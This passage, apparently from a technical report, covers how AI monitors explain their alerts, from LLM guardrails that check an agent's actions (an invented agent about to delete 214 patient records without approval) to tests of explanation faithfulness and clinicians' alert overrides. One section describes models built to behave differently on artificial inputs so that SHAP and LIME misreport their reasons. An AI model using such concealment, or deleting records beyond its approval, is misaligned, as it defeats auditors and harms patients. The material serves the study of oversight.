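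The selective voice interrupted people much less (2.1 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Average trust was almost the same (4.96 and 4.95). Usefulness ratings fell from 4.5 to 3.7 because of the events where the voice stayed silent. When it instead waited 20 seconds to speak, passengers found the message about as useful as an immediate one and the timing more appropriate.

People disagreed about whether the voice should mention the pedestrian. Some saw no need to hear about something they could see through the windscreen. Others had been using the voice to check what the car had detected, and one complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". People who had trusted automated cars least before the experiment tended to rate the selective voice lower, relative to the voice that explained everything. They valued hearing "yielding to a pedestrian" because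 it confirmed that the car had detected her.

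## What can a language-model guardrail say about an action it flags?

A language model can check an AI agent's next action against a safety policy, much as the judges compared a driving model's text with its path. These guardrails differ in how much they return besides the verdict and in how reliable that additional output is.

### One deletion, four reports

The following case is invented. A hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its patient database. A clerk asks the agent to clear out duplicates and adds, "My manager is fine with this." At 15:12 the agent is about to delete 214 patient records. The hospital's policy for the agent has 12 clauses, and clause 7 forbids deleting patient records without written approval from the records manager. The approvals log has no entry for this request. The guardrail blocks the deletion, and its alert could take any of four forms:

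| Form | Alert |
|---|---|
| Score | Probability safe: 0.06. Limit: 0.20. |
| Hazard category | Unsafe: data loss. |
| Clause citation | Unsafe, policy 7. |
| Written rationale | The agent is about to delete 214 patient records. Clause 7 requires written approval from the records manager. The clerk wrote that a manager agreed, but the approvals log has no entry for this request. Blocked. |

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so software can read off the probability of the answer "safe" and compare it with a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, built a monitor that raises an alarm at the first turn of a conversation where this probability falls below the threshold. One of their methods for setting the threshold takes conversations that people have already labelled and picks the highest value λ for which

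*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

Here *n* is the number of safe conversations in the sample, *R*(λ) is the share of them the threshold would flag, and ε is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 199 safe conversations and a limit of 10%, the threshold may flag at most 19 of them.

The limit in the alert therefore means that, on average, no more than one safe conversation in ten will set off an alarm, provided that future conversations resemble the sample. But the clerk still doesn't know what is wrong with the deletion. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many harmful conversations the monitor misses, which depends on how good the probabilities are. When the monitor used probabilities from Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in one collection. When it used probabilities from a model trained specifically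 for another collection, it caught nearly all the harmful conversations there.

With a hazard category, the clerk can see what kind of harm is at stake, and the hospital can count its alerts by type. But someone has to draw up the categories in advance. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), for example, sorts its 300 test cases into file operations, network access, code execution, credential exposure, data exfiltration and system configuration. None of these would show her that an approval is missing.

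"Policy 7" points her to the missing approval if she has the policy at hand and nobody has renumbered it since. The written rationale adds the facts that the guardrail matched to that policy. With those facts, she can ask the records manager for approval, or object that he already signed a paper form that nobody entered in the log.

Many guardrails combine these forms. Yang's AgentTrust checks each command, file operation or database query before it runs. Its report contains a decision (allow, warn, block or send to a person for review), a risk level, a confidence score, the rules that fired, the categories of risk and an explanation. On the 300 test cases, the decision was right 95.0% of the time, but the risk level was right only 73.7% of the time. AgentTrust also sends an action for review if the language model it uses doesn't respond. The report then has to make this clear, or the reader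 will look for a fault in the action.

### From policy to verdict

To enforce a new rule, the makers of a guardrail with fixed categories usually have to retrain it. Other guardrails receive the policy as text along with each case, so the hospital can change a rule by editing a sentence. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, divide the work of such a guardrail into three steps, which for the deletion would go like this:

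1. Intent. The model works out what the request amounts to. The clerk speaks of clearing out duplicates, but the action is a deletion of 214 patient records. Her remark about the manager is a claim of approval.
2. Policy. The model picks out the clauses that could apply and tests the action against each. A clause about sending data outside the hospital doesn't apply. Clause 7 does, and its requirement of written approval is not met.
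3. Verdict. The model writes "unsafe, policy 7".

LPG writes only the verdict, so the clerk would get the clause number but no account of how the model arrived at it. Li and colleagues trained it to carry out the first two steps in ten "latent tokens", which are lists of numbers inside the network that nobody can read as text. LPG takes about 0.75 seconds per case, while a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning takes 8.4 seconds.

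### Turning a policy document into rules

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines a language model's judgement with written rules. People write most of the rules in *AgentSpec* by hand, whereas ShieldAgent uses GPT-4o to extract them from policy documents such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act. GPT-4o records each policy's scope, defined terms and source, then translates the policy into temporal logic. For example, a clause might become "if the agent deletes patient records, written approval exists". Further rounds split up vague rules and merge duplicates, and human experts can correct the result. The system then groups the rules by the actions they govern.

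When the agent is about to act, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules for that action. It plans how to establish each fact, for instance by searching the approvals log, and uses software tools to mark each one true or false. Code then checks the rules, and ShieldAgent returns a verdict, a list of broken rules and a written explanation.

A broken rule does not automatically block the action, because GPT-4o may have extracted it wrongly. Each rule *r* has a learned weight θ(*r*), and the system computes

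*P*(act) = exp(sum of θ(*r*) over the rules obeyed if the agent acts) / *Z*

It does the same for not acting, and *Z* makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The action counts as safe if *P*(act) − *P*(don't act) is at least ε, a tolerance the operator sets.

Suppose clause 7 is the only relevant rule, with a weight of 2, and the tolerance ε is −0.1. Without approval, deleting breaks the rule and not deleting obeys it, so deleting has a probability of 0.12 and not deleting has a probability of 0.88. The difference is −0.76, and ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. With approval, both options obey the rule, so the difference is 0 and ShieldAgent allows the deletion. But if the weight were only 0.1, the difference without approval would be −0.05, and ShieldAgent would allow the deletion even though it broke the rule. A full explanation of the verdict therefore has to include the weights and the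 tolerance as well as the broken rules.

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on web agents under attack in six environments. They report that it found 90.1% of the broken rules, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. It also reduced queries to commercial models by 64.7% and running time by 58.2%. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, which turns a safety request into a plan and then into code that checks the agent's actions.

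Once ShieldAgent has its rules and facts, anyone can recheck the logic, as with a proof tree. But a language model still translates the policy into rules and supplies the facts. If the model recorded the clerk's remark as written approval, the code would apply the rules correctly but still conclude that the deletion is allowed. Translation errors are easier to catch than factual ones, because an expert can review a rule once, before it affects thousands of verdicts.

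### Taking the clause away

A guardrail that judges the policy text directly has no weights or logic to recheck. Li and colleagues tested whether the violated clause affected the verdict. They took cases that broke a policy, deleted only the violated clauses from the policy and ran the guardrail again. The correct verdict was then "safe", since nothing left in the policy prohibited the behaviour.

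Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, correctly switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to enforce user-written policies, switched in only 36%. In the remaining cases, an alert citing the violated clause would have named a rule whose removal did not change the verdict. A hospital that removed clause 7 might find that its guardrail still blocked deletions.

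Li and colleagues attribute this partly to what the models learned in training about which content looks harmful. That can't be the whole explanation, because all three models mostly answered "safe" when the researchers removed the entire policy. The models seem more likely to flag content when they are given a list of rules, sometimes even if the relevant rule is missing. Some of the unchanged verdicts may also have been right, if another clause covered the same behaviour and the labellers missed it.

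The order of the clauses also affected the guardrails' verdicts, although it makes no difference to what the hospital permits. When Li and colleagues reordered the clauses, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The version of Qwen3-4B that reasons in writing stayed at about 77% accuracy, but its verdict on a given case was the same only 89% of the time.

LPG's training used a different list of clauses with each example to prevent these faults. The evidence that this worked is mixed. LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy across two test sets, but its large lead was on the set without clause removals, where it scored 96.9% and DynaGuard-8B scored 81.7%. On the set with removed and reordered clauses, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%, although LPG is half the size. The clause-removal experiment tested only the three existing models, not LPG.

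### When the rationale contradicts the verdict

A guardrail may write that the log contains no approval for a deletion and then allow the deletion. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) call this under-enforcement in *ConsisGuard*. In over-enforcement, the guardrail blocks an action even though its rationale identifies no problem.

To measure such failures, a language model gave each output two scores from 1 to 10, one for how correctly the rationale applies the policy to the case and one for how well the verdict follows from the rationale. The consistency score is a weighted average of the two.

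The researchers then trained a guardrail, ConsisGuard, to score better. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write rationales for cases with known verdicts, and kept only the consistent ones as training examples. They also located the parts of the network that produce the rationale and the verdict, and adjusted them to keep the two linked as they were in the best examples. On harmful prompts, the larger version's consistency rose from 8.39 to 9.36 and its F1 from 69.9 to 81.6 (on a scale of 0 to 100).

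A standard training method, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers, produced higher consistency (9.65) but a slightly lower F1 (80.7) than the other training method. A guardrail can be consistent and still wrong if its rationale misreads the case and its verdict follows from that misreading. The difference in consistency between the two methods may also mean little, because it is smaller than the gap between the two scores the paper gives for the untrained model (8.39 in one table and 8.02 in another). The tests covered only harmful text, not the actions of agents.

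As with the driving model, agreement between the text and the decision doesn't show that the text produced the decision. ConsisGuard and LPG both learned from rationales written by a model that was given the correct verdict and had to justify it. Li and colleagues chose this method to keep the reasoning consistent with the verdict, which it does.

### Can a guardrail find every broken rule?

An alert that cites one broken rule may omit others. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could list every rule broken in a conversation between a user and a chatbot. They used 1,000 conversations from ten domains, including privacy, fraud and critical infrastructure, and wrote three policies for each.

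The simplest policies contain about 16 independent rules, such as clause 7. Policies at the next level also have rules that depend on each other. Such a rule might waive clause 7 for test records, or also require a lawyer's approval if the patient has filed a complaint. The hardest policies state such rules in invented terms that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. Conversations broke five to seven rules on average.

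Ten frontier models received the whole policy at once. Only two of the five guard models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, could return a list of rules, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that asks about one rule at a time and supplies any related rules with it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model found exactly the right set:

| Model | Input | Single rules | Dependent rules | New vocabulary |
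|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Exact match is a strict standard because one missed rule makes the whole list wrong. Of the rules that appeared in either GPT-5.5's list or the correct one, 10.3% appeared in only one of them. With the new vocabulary, the figure was 30.8%. The scores exclude the 7.9% of cases that GPT-5.5 declined to answer.

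gpt-oss-safeguard-120B struggled with dependent rules mostly because it had to sort through the policy. Its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the researchers did the sorting for it. A hospital could do the same by keeping each rule together with its exceptions, but it would have to run the guardrail once per rule.

The mistakes show how a plausible citation can be wrong. With single rules, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own. With dependent rules, models tended to apply an exception because of one suggestive phrase, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. The clerk's "My manager is fine with this" could mislead a guardrail in the same way.

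Errors in the answer key may explain part of the shortfall. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of other models decided which rules each conversation had broken. Human experts checked a sample and agreed with over 90% of it, but even a small share of wrong labels would prevent many exact matches. Nobody has measured the performance of trained human auditors on the same task.

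### Is a written rationale worth the wait?

A rationale lets the clerk correct a mistake without knowing anything about language models. It also suits a policy that keeps changing, because it can refer to a clause the hospital added yesterday. Reviewers can examine the rationales later, too. If the guardrail treats a spoken agreement as written approval in ten rationales in one week, the hospital knows it has to reword clause 7.

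Reasoning can also improve the verdict. It made Qwen3-4B more responsive to the removed clause, and when Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 reason for longer, its score on policies in the new vocabulary rose by 14.5 points on a measure that gives credit for near misses. But these results support reasoning before the verdict, and the clerk doesn't need to see that reasoning, nearly all of which LPG hides.

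The main drawback of written reasoning is that it takes longer. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B took 0.24 seconds per case without written reasoning and 8.4 seconds with it. Its average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.1%, and its F1 from 49.4 to 64.6. For an agent that takes 50 actions, the longer checks would add about seven minutes.

Reasoning can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a training method that gives a guardrail 1.5 points when reasoning corrects a wrong verdict and deducts 1.25 when it overturns a right one. When the verdict would have been right with or without reasoning, the method treats the reasoning as unnecessary and gives it somewhat less credit in easy cases. The rationale in such a case may be true and well written without having changed the verdict.

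A hospital could have the guardrail return a verdict and a clause number for every action, and write a rationale only when it blocks one. This would keep most of the benefit and let most of the agent's actions go through without delay. Because the rationale would come after the verdict, it could not have caused the verdict, and an engineer repairing the guardrail should not treat it as a record of what happened inside the model. The clerk can still use the rationale, because she can check whether the agent was about to delete 214 records and whether the log contains an approval.

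## How can one check that an explanation names the real trigger?

One has to experiment on a guardrail to find out whether its rationale describes why it blocked an action. The same is true of any explanation that software adds after a monitor raises an alert.

### Correct, faithful, plausible

An alert is correct if the danger is real. Its explanation is faithful if it names what made the monitor fire, and plausible if someone who knows the field finds it convincing. Any of these can hold without the other two. Suppose that a learned model watches ward patients and alerts when it predicts that one of them will deteriorate. Here are three invented alerts:

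| The patient | What made the monitor fire | Reason in the message | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets much worse that evening | Falling oxygen | "Admitted on a Tuesday" | Only the alert is correct |
| Is well | Extra observations that students charted for practice | "14 sets of observations today" | Only the explanation is faithful |
| Is well | A long hospital stay | "Oxygen falling" (from 97% to 95%) | Only the explanation is plausible |

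The last alert is the hardest to detect, because a nurse who reads the message has no reason to doubt it. The first may do more harm, since she could dismiss an alert she should have acted on.

Asking clinicians to rate explanations measures how plausible the explanations seem to them. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which developers prioritized making the model interpretable, while clinicians prioritized whether its output made clinical sense. A panel of doctors could therefore approve the "oxygen falling" message and reject the one about 14 sets of observations, even though only the second correctly describes what triggered the alert.

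### The replay test

To test faithfulness, an engineer can change the facts that an explanation names and run the monitor again:

1. Freeze the monitor, including its threshold, and replay the stored trace of each alert unchanged. Every alert should fire again.
2. Set the conditions named in the explanation to values that don't alert, and leave everything else alone. Count the alerts that vanish.
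3. Restore the named conditions and set all the other inputs to values that don't alert. Count the alerts that persist.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same number of inputs picked at random, for comparison.

Suppose that a hospital does this with 200 alerts from a model with 20 inputs, and that each message names two of them. The invented results are:

| | Persists on the named inputs alone | Doesn't persist | Total |
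|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes without the named inputs | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Stays on without them | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

So 75% of the alerts vanish in step 2 and 60% persist in step 3. If only 8% vanish and 5% persist with random pairs of inputs, the messages carry real information about the monitor. In 50 cases the alert depended on the named inputs but also needed others, so the message was incomplete. In 20 cases the named inputs were enough to trigger the alert, but so was something else. The 30 cases that failed both steps are the ones to check for false reasons.

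A message that named all 20 inputs would pass both steps every time. The percentages are only comparable between explanations of the same length.

The test tries only one replacement value for each input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes exact versions of both steps, which consider every possible value and produce the logicians' sufficient and counterfactual sets.

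### When the replay test misleads

If two causes are each enough to trigger an alert, removing one of them doesn't stop it. For example, the either-sign monitor might raise an alert for a patient with both fast breathing and low blood pressure, with a message that names the breathing. In step 2, the alert stays on because of the low blood pressure, so the explanation seems wrong even though fast breathing was a real cause. Step 3 corrects this mistake by showing that fast breathing alone keeps the alert on.

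Some true reasons fail both steps. Suppose the monitor alerts on low oxygen, or on fast breathing together with low blood pressure, and the patient has all three. A message that names only the breathing fails step 2 because the low oxygen triggers the alert anyway, and it fails step 3 because fast breathing alone doesn't trigger it. But if the engineer first sets the oxygen to normal and then changes the breathing rate, the alert vanishes. An engineer should therefore test the 30 doubtful cases in the table further before calling them false.

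A replay can also create an impossible patient, just as changing a loan without changing its instalment created an impossible applicant. If the engineer sets the day's lowest oxygen level to 96% but leaves the current level at 84%, the model gets a record unlike any in its training, and its score becomes unpredictable. If the alert then disappears, that may show only how the model responds to impossible data. The problem is worse in step 3 because that step replaces nearly the whole record.

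Engineers can take replacement values from similar cases, as in the loan study, or fill in the values they would expect given the remaining inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the second method keeps the cases realistic but requires an estimate of how all the inputs depend on one another. It gives the same answers as independent replacement only when the inputs are unrelated.

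Another approach, called "Remove and Retrain", is to retrain the model without the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much worse it performs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes this method and points out that people who need an explanation often have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a new model, so the result is at best indirect evidence about the one that raised the alert.

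Neither step separates the trigger from conditions that already held. In the potassium example, deleting the 14:20 order stops the alert, and so does lowering the 5.8 result from 06:10. An engineer can tell them apart by shifting each event's time in the trace. Moving the order an hour later delays the alert to 15:20, but moving the result an hour earlier leaves the alert at 14:20, so the order is the trigger.

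### Different methods, different reasons

Few teams run a full replay test. Many compare explanation methods instead, and the methods often conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, and hardly at all about the exact numbers.

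The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four collections of data. One of their measures is the share of inputs that two methods' top lists have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-*k* lists) ÷ *k*

A stricter measure, rank agreement, also requires each shared input to have the same position in both rankings. On a network that classified news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which means they put about one word in the same position at most. On a network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two methods that score single pixels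 had almost no correlation (0.001).

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners. In 86% of the answers, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

Two explanations that name different triggers can both be faithful. Suppose a risk score is three times a patient's excess breathing rate plus her excess temperature, and that on suitable scales these excesses are 0.1 and 2. A method that measures how fast the score rises with each input ranks breathing first, by 3 to 1, while one that measures how much each input adds to the present score ranks temperature first, by 2 to 0.3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from 2026, traces many disagreements to such differences and argues that asking which method is correct is usually a mistake. It recommends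 that anyone who publishes attributions report the choices behind them, such as what each input was compared with.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare users some confusion. But two methods that both rely on impossible patients can agree and still be wrong, so agreement can't replace a replay test.

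### Heat maps of an untrained network

A heat map drawn over a camera image is persuasive when it highlights the object, as with the bridge shadow that made a car brake. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test of whether such a map depends on the network at all. The test replaces the network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and redraws the map. A second version trains a network on shuffled labels, so it can't learn anything true about the images. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the original network had learned.

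The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a similar fault in layer-wise relevance propagation, whose map still showed the structure of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. Maps like these can look right because they follow the edges in the picture, which are there whatever the network has learned.

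*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the verdict on particular methods. It found that the test's outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its maps looked different for a random network. The choice of images probably matters because in a photograph of a single bird, any map that follows edges ends up on the bird.

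Recent papers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects, the kind a car needs, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new design of image classifier. The test works best as a first filter, because a method that passes may still highlight the wrong part of the road. A method that fails on a carmaker's own images is no use for debugging that carmaker's network.

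### Models built to hide their reasons

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a case, and some of these copies look unlike any real case, which a dishonest builder can exploit. For example, a hospital model could rank patients by insurance when a record is real and by blood pressure when it looks artificial. Nearly all of its decisions about real patients would depend on insurance, but SHAP would report blood pressure because most of the outputs it analysed would come from the blood pressure rule.

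*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that manipulation can produce arbitrary attributions with almost no change in the model's predictions, and lists this among the common ways attributions fail. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to such attacks, and warn of "fair washing", in which an explanation makes a biased model look fair.

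The replay test has the same weakness if its replacement values look artificial. An auditor who suspects a supplier of deliberate concealment could instead compare real patients who are alike except for their insurance, or ask for the code. A hospital that built its own model has less reason to worry about deliberate concealment, but a model can also behave differently on unnatural records by accident.

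### Shapley values and irrelevant inputs

Computing Shapley values on the yes-or-no decision gave the irrelevant age a value of 0 in the either-sign monitor. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows with a small example that this remedy can fail. The example's inputs are abstract, so suppose that they describe a cooling plant with three pumps and a maintenance cover. The monitor stays silent only if the cover is shut and exactly one pump is running. One night the cover is shut, no pump is running, and the alert fires.

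Starting any one pump would stop the alert, but opening the cover would not. The cover is therefore irrelevant in the logicians' sense, meaning that it belongs to no sufficient set and no counterfactual set. Marques-Silva and Huang compute Shapley values by averaging the output over every combination of the inputs not yet fixed. If an alert counts as 1 and silence as 0, each pump gets 0.12 and the cover gets −0.17, the largest in absolute value.

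The minus sign makes sense because a shut cover makes an alert less likely on average across all possible plant states. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the cover played no part in this alert and could not have prevented it. They are right about the practical danger, since an operator who read "largest influence: maintenance cover" would inspect the cover while the plant heated up.

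To see how common this is, they checked all 65,534 yes-or-no functions of four inputs, excluding the two whose output never changes. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one of the 16 possible cases, and in 1.90% an irrelevant input came first. Across all cases, the shares are about 10% and 0.16%. The count gives every function equal weight, including many that nobody would build into a monitor, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often its own messages are wrong.

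*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that such functions exist for any number of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues report that the fault also occurs in models whose score changes smoothly, and argue that researchers should reassess the most important conclusions they have drawn with SHAP. Other papers have accepted the criticism, including *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from database research.

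The critics now want to repair Shapley values rather than abandon them. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes keeping the formula but changing the value it divides among the inputs. A set of inputs is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the cooling plant, the cover then gets 0 and each pump gets a third. The either-sign and both-signs monitors still get identical values, so the change doesn't fix every fault.

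Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with SHAP's on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap between the two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a classic set of flower measurements and 0 on images of handwritten digits. These figures measure how much the rankings differ, not whether people make better decisions with the new one. For complicated models, the new scores guarantee an output only over a sample of cases.

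SHAP remains the usual choice in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found that 64 studies used explanation methods, most often SHAP.

### Alerts with a recorded cause

In most hospitals, nobody knows what the correct explanation would have been. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used a hospital that records something close to the right answer. The early-warning system at the Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane, Australia, raises a "red flag" when a vital sign becomes dangerous, and records which sign it was. The researchers trained models on ward records from 2016 to early 2018 to predict a red flag within the next eight hours, then checked whether the input that the explanation ranked first matched the sign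 that later set off the first flag.

They counted only correct predictions and accepted any version of the right sign, such as the lowest oxygen level when oxygen was the cause. Deep Taylor Decomposition, in the table, is an attribution method that traces a neural network's output back through its layers.

| Model and explanation method | Top input matched the recorded sign | Share led by administrative data | Match without those cases |
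|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 75–80% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 75–80% |
| Neural network, Deep Taylor Decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | 75–80% |

The administrative data were mostly the length of the patient's stay, which can never match a vital sign. The whole improvement comes from leaving those cases out, because this removes only misses. For the decision trees, 48 of every 100 cases match, and leaving out 37 misses raises the match rate from 48% to 76% (48 of 63).

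Brankovic and colleagues consider the higher figures clinically relevant, and they are for a nurse, because a vital sign named in the message is the right one to watch about three times in four. How impressive this is depends on how often one would be right by always naming the hospital's most common cause.

The study is a flawed test of faithfulness because it checked explanations against what the early-warning system recorded about the patient hours later, not against what influenced the model's output. If the decision trees relied on the length of stay, SHAP was right to put it first, and the study counted a faithful explanation as a miss. An explanation that always named oxygen, whatever the model had used, would have scored a match every time oxygen set off the flag. The earlier simulation of faulty sensors has the same limit, because it checked explanations against which sensor was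 broken, not against what the detector had computed.

The explanations also agreed less than the headline figure suggests. All the methods gave the same top input in 84% of cases, but the same top two in only 20% and the same top three in under 3%. The 84% is also hard to reconcile with the table, where administrative data was the top input in 37% of the explanations for one model and 2.7% for another. Explanations for those two models can't have shared a top input in more than about two-thirds of cases, unless the researchers compared them on a different group of patients.

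Part of the disagreement came from the models. When scores were summed over all patients, SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition picked the same five inputs for the neural network and differed only in the order. Two models can predict the same red flag from different signs, in which case two different explanations may both be faithful.

A single patient can show what is at stake. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, took a case from the same project in which the model had correctly predicted deterioration. One method put the vital sign that later set off the alarm first. None of the three factors from the other method was that sign. (Rahman and colleagues showed both to clinicians, whose reactions belong with the evidence on how people use explanations.)

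It would be better to check explanations against a monitor whose workings are known. The hospital could apply SHAP to the early-warning rules, which record the sign that triggered each alert, and count how often SHAP ranks that sign first. Simulated data allows a similar check on neural networks. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses such data to test whether attribution methods credit the right inputs. The pictures with a digit and a shape also allow this check, because the label depends on only one of the two objects. There is little reason to trust a method on an unknown rule if it fails on a known one, although success on simple rules may not carry over to a large network.

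### Would a readable model make the test unnecessary?

Rudin proposes using models that people can read. This would avoid these difficulties because the reasons given in an alert could come directly from the model, which would make the explanation faithful by design.

The usual argument for complex models is that they predict better. Krishna and colleagues write that deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler models, and that this is why people are interested in explaining them afterwards. Rudin disputes the claim about accuracy. No general argument can settle which kind of model is more accurate for a particular hospital, but the hospital can train both kinds on its own records and compare how many deteriorations each catches for the same number of false alarms.

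A second reply is that seeing a model's reasons may not help users catch its errors. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. This result doesn't count against the claim that readable models give faithful reasons.

Readable models can also give implausible reasons. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares three models that predict whether a child will return to hospital within 30 days. Senior health administrators had suggested only one of the five leading inputs in the logistic regression, the kind of model clinicians trust most, compared with at least three for each of the other two models. The logistic regression's leading inputs included both the number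 of earlier hospital stays and the square of that number, so a reader has to combine the two weights to know how one more stay changes the risk.

Developers can lose the advantage of a readable model by explaining it with the wrong tool. The functions that Marques-Silva and Huang use to argue against Shapley values are small decision trees, which anyone can read from top to bottom. An operator who read the cooling plant's tree would be led to the pumps, but the Shapley values for the same tree rank the cover first.

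If the complex model catches more deteriorations, the hospital has to weigh the additional patients caught against the alerts that give a false reason. The replay test can help show how many such alerts there are. In the invented results above, at most 30 alerts in 200 had a reason that failed both steps, and a hospital might accept that for a model that caught ten more patients in every hundred. It would be harder to accept if most of the 30 alerts had named a drug that a doctor might then have stopped.

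## Do explanations improve how clinicians respond to alerts?

A faithful explanation helps a patient only if a clinician reads it and makes a better decision because of it. Many alerts have no such effect because clinicians override them, meaning they close the alert and carry on with what they were doing.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Override rates vary widely between alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in 2026, notes that they can exceed 90%. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, or about 60%.

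*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found a lower override rate. The alerts were about the use of NSAIDs, painkillers such as ibuprofen, in patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology.

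Nearly all of those overrides (845 of 882) concerned patients who had already taken an NSAID. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients and, by subtraction, only about 4% for everyone else. If a patient has taken the drug for years without trouble, the doctor has a reason to continue it that the genetic result doesn't reflect. A clearer explanation of the gene probably wouldn't change the doctor's decision, which might be correct.

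An override can also mean that the doctor plans to deal with the problem in another way. Users who overrode the blood-pressure alert had to choose a reason, and in 650 of the 742 overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These records don't prove that they did what they said, but designers can use them to correct the alert.

The drug allergy paper describes how repeated false alerts can lead clinicians into a dangerous habit of overriding even true alerts without thinking, much as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "P". *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites a large academic hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Of these, 92% were later judged clinically insignificant, leaving about four significant alerts per admission.

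Many of these unhelpful alerts are correct. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, most of the medication alerts had appropriate content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. An explanation can help a doctor recognize an irrelevant alert sooner, but she still has to spend time on the other 44 alerts, and longer messages would add to that time.

### Why higher acceptance can be a worse result

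A clinician may like an explanation, trust the system more because of it, or follow the system's advice more often. Any of these can happen even when the advice is wrong. To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers have to measure how often clinicians accept correct alerts and reject false ones. Better decisions in an experiment still may not improve patients' health.

Suppose that a hospital tries three messages on the same 100 alerts, of which 40 are correct and 60 are false. The invented results are:

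| Message | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Total accepted | Right responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 30 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 45 | 75 |
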